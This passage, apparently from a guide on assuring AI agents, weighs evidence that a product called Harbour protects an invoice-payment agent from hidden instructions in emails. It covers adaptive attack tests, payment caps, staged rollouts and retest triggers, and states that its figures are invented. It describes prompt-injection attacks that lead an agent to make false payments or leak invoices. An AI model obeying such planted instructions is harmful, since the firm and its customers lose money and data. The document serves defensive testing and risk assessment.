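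The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a published case with modest resources. It is weaker evidence for the particular method, which one of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped invent. Habli and colleagues found little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money.

For Harbour, the buyer could pay a colleague or consultant to argue that the expected loss will exceed $160,000. Suppose this reviewer notices that the testers never tried attachments. The firm can test attachments, or strip them from incoming mail until it does. The assessment below assumes it strips them.

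### Weighing the evidence for Harbour

The supplier and the testers have produced five pieces of evidence. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | What it changes in the estimate |
|---|---|
| The supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Nothing in the success rate. The supplier is more likely to investigate a fraud properly, which may prevent a repeat |
| A table lists controls for ten out of ten OWASP categories | Nothing. It tells the testers which controls to attack |
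| None of 300 fixed attacks succeeded | Clumsy attacks probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but nobody tried them without Harbour |
| 6 of 200 adaptive attacks succeeded, against 30 of 200 at baseline | Skilled attempts succeed about 3% of the time with Harbour and 15% without |
| Other customers had no incidents in 20 agent-years | Skilled attempts may be rarer than the firm assumed |

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why the first two count for so little. Evidence has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and one measure of its weight is:

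weight = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance if it is false. Suppose 95% of suppliers with a good framework would publish a full coverage table, and so would 90% of those with a useless one. The table then has a weight of 0.03 out of a maximum of 1. The adaptive test has a weight close to 1 as evidence that Harbour has some effect, because luck alone would produce a gap as large as 6 against 30 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tests.

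At 200 skilled attempts a year, the expected loss is $600,000 without Harbour and $120,000 with it. Changing one assumption at a time gives a range for the residual risk:

| Assumption | Starting value | Plausible range | Expected loss a year with Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attempts a year | 200 | 10 to 1,000 | $6,000 to $600,000 |
| Success rate with Harbour | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% | $44,000 to $256,000 |
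| Loss per success | $20,000 | $10,000 to $40,000 | $60,000 to $240,000 |

The number of skilled attempts matters far more than anything else in the table. At the low end, most of the 200 hidden instructions are clumsy, and these could cost a total of $38,000 if 1% of them succeed. At the high end, criminals have learned that the agent pays and send five times as many emails. A larger adaptive test would narrow the range only in the second row.

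The clean record is evidence about the first row. If the other customers' agents each handle 40,000 invoices a year, their 20 agent-years cover 800,000 invoices. If skilled attempts were as common there as the firm assumed, those agents would have made about 12 false payments, and the chance of making none would be about 1 in 160,000. By the rule of three, the expected number of false payments was probably no more than three. At a 3% success rate, three false payments would take 100 skilled attempts, so a firm of this size would face at most 50 a year.

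This holds only if the other customers would have noticed a fraud. If they notice a quarter of frauds, the limit rises from 50 to 200. The buyer should ask whether those customers check their payments against their suppliers' statements, and whether the framework supplier's record includes customers who have left.

She can also check the number directly by sending last year's 200 emails to the unprotected copy of her agent, with the dummy bank connected. If about 30 of them produce false payments, the emails were as effective as the testers' attacks. If only one or two do, the firm faces the equivalent of about ten skilled attempts a year.

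### Reject, accept with limits, or measure further

Harbour costs $40,000 a year. The buyer could also cap total payments to new accounts at $2,000 a week until a person has phoned the supplier, which would cost $6,000 a year in staff time. The figures below include these costs and the expected fraud losses.

| Choice | 200 skilled attempts a year | 10 skilled attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $600,000 | $30,000 |
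| Harbour only | $160,000 | $46,000 |
| Cap only | $66,000 | $9,000 |
| Harbour and the cap | $58,000 | $46,600 |

The cap is worth having in both columns. It also limits the loss from new accounts to $104,000 a year, no matter how many attacks succeed, as long as ordinary code enforces the cap and the phone call goes to a number already on file.

With the cap, Harbour pays for itself only above about 167 skilled attempts a year. The clean record suggests no more than 50, so Harbour would save at most about $12,000 a year. The buyer should set the cap and turn Harbour down unless the supplier will accept $12,000 or she finds that the other customers rarely notice fraud. The supplier's top claim is probably true, but the cap costs less than Harbour and cuts expected fraud losses by more.

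The verdict covers only false payments. A payment limit does not stop an agent from forwarding customers' invoices to a stranger, so that risk needs a limit on permissions, such as letting the agent send mail only to addresses on file. If the agent has to email other addresses to do its work, Harbour may be worth buying to prevent such leaks, but the testers would first have to measure how well it does so.

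If a framework works but leaves more risk than the firm can bear, the firm can accept it with limits. It makes sense to reject the framework if a cheaper control is enough, or if the framework fails a condition the two sides agreed on before the test. A large firm that still cannot decide can install the framework in stages and measure its effect.

### A staged rollout in random order

Medical researchers call this design a stepped wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes it as a trial in which every participant eventually gets the treatment, in random order. It suits treatments that will probably do more good than harm, or that can't be delivered to everyone at once.

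Suppose a retail group has 24 teams, each with its own invoice agent. It installs Harbour for four teams every two months, in an order drawn by lot, and counts near misses, which here are payment orders to unknown accounts. A fixed rule blocks these orders in every team, so the teams that get Harbour last do not lose money while they wait. Suppose also that attacks double over the trial and that Harbour halves the near misses.

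| Two-month period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with Harbour | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Near misses per team without Harbour | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | – |
| Near misses per team with Harbour | – | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

An analyst who pooled all the periods would find a reduction of only about a third, because most of the protected months come late, when attacks are more common. Comparing teams within the same period gives the correct reduction, a half. Researchers do not always take this precaution. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found that only six of ten published analyses reported how the outcome changed over time.

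The trial would produce about 50 near misses among unprotected teams in periods 2 to 6, barely enough to detect a halving. It would need more near misses if some teams attract far more attacks than others. The group can reduce that problem by dividing the teams into those that attract many attacks and those that attract few, then drawing lots within each set. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* describes this approach as often feasible.

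Managers may cause more trouble than the statistics. The head of the busiest team will want to go first, and letting her do so brings back the selection effect that the lottery removed. Teams also want to know their start date so that they can prepare, as *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes. They may start checking invoices more carefully before Harbour arrives. Any change to the model has to happen for all teams on the same day.

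Criminals can also distort the comparison. If Harbour blocks a gang at one team and the gang moves on to an unprotected team, near misses rise there and Harbour looks more effective than it is. The group can check for this by looking for the same sender or account number across teams.

Some firms will object to delaying a protection they believe in. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts this objection when the delay is mainly for measurement and nobody seriously doubts the benefit. But if the group's engineers can install Harbour for only four teams at a time, some teams have to wait anyway, and drawing lots to decide the order adds no delay.

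### How much evidence an agent merits

A trial with 24 teams would be far too much for an agent that tidies meeting notes. Haddon-Cave complained of military safety cases whose cost was out of proportion to the risks they covered. Engineering standards avoid this by setting levels of assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a case for a lower level can make weaker claims and use less evidence.

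The level should depend on what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it, which may be much worse than anything it does in normal use. A note-taking agent that runs under the finance director's account should have the same level as the payment agents until it has its own account.

| Agent | Worst plausible loss | Evidence worth asking for |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies meeting notes and cannot send anything | A few hours' work | One page of questions, and an attempt to make it do something forbidden |
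| Drafts payments for a person to send | One false payment, if the person misses it | The same, plus false invoices planted in that person's queue |
| Sends payments under a fixed cap | About $100,000 a year | The same checks on the cap, plus adaptive attacks with a baseline, on the model in use |
| Sends payments with no cap | The firm's cash | All of these, plus a counter-case, a stress scenario and, in a large firm, a staged rollout |

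The buyer can also work out when to stop testing. If an agent's expected loss is $2,000 a year, a $30,000 red-team test cannot pay for itself within a decade, whatever it finds. She would do better to remove a permission, or to accept the risk and record who accepted it.

### When to test again

A verdict applies only to the system the testers examined. The robot maker's case by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues limits its claim about code checks to a particular model version, scaffolding and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the new version passes. An invoice agent could similarly be restricted to drafting payments after a change.

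| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The success rates with and without the framework | Adaptive attacks on both copies. Tests of limits in ordinary code still stand |
| A new tool | The list of attack paths | An attempt at every forbidden action through the new tool, and attacks that combine it with the old ones |
| Wider permissions | The loss per success, and perhaps the level of evidence | The loss estimate first, then any tests the new level requires |
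| A new class of attack | The claim that the testers were as good as criminals | The new attack and variations on it, against both copies |

Small changes can trigger a retest too. If a developer adds the agent to a group of accounts that can edit supplier records, its permissions widen even though nobody has changed the agent itself. The firm should compare the agent's actual tools and permissions with the tested list every week, which a short program can do.

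Some triggers come from outside the firm. Hawkins recommends deciding in advance what evidence would contradict the case, then monitoring for it. For Harbour, that could be a false payment at another customer, or a month in which the mailbox receives 50 hidden instructions instead of the usual 17. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that a case for an agent should record what remains unknown and which events would invalidate the case.

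The verdict also needs an expiry date, because criminals can get better at attacking the agent without setting off any of these triggers. Twelve months is probably too long for an agent that can make payments without a limit. For the agent that tidies meeting notes, the firm could repeat its single test whenever it renews the licence.
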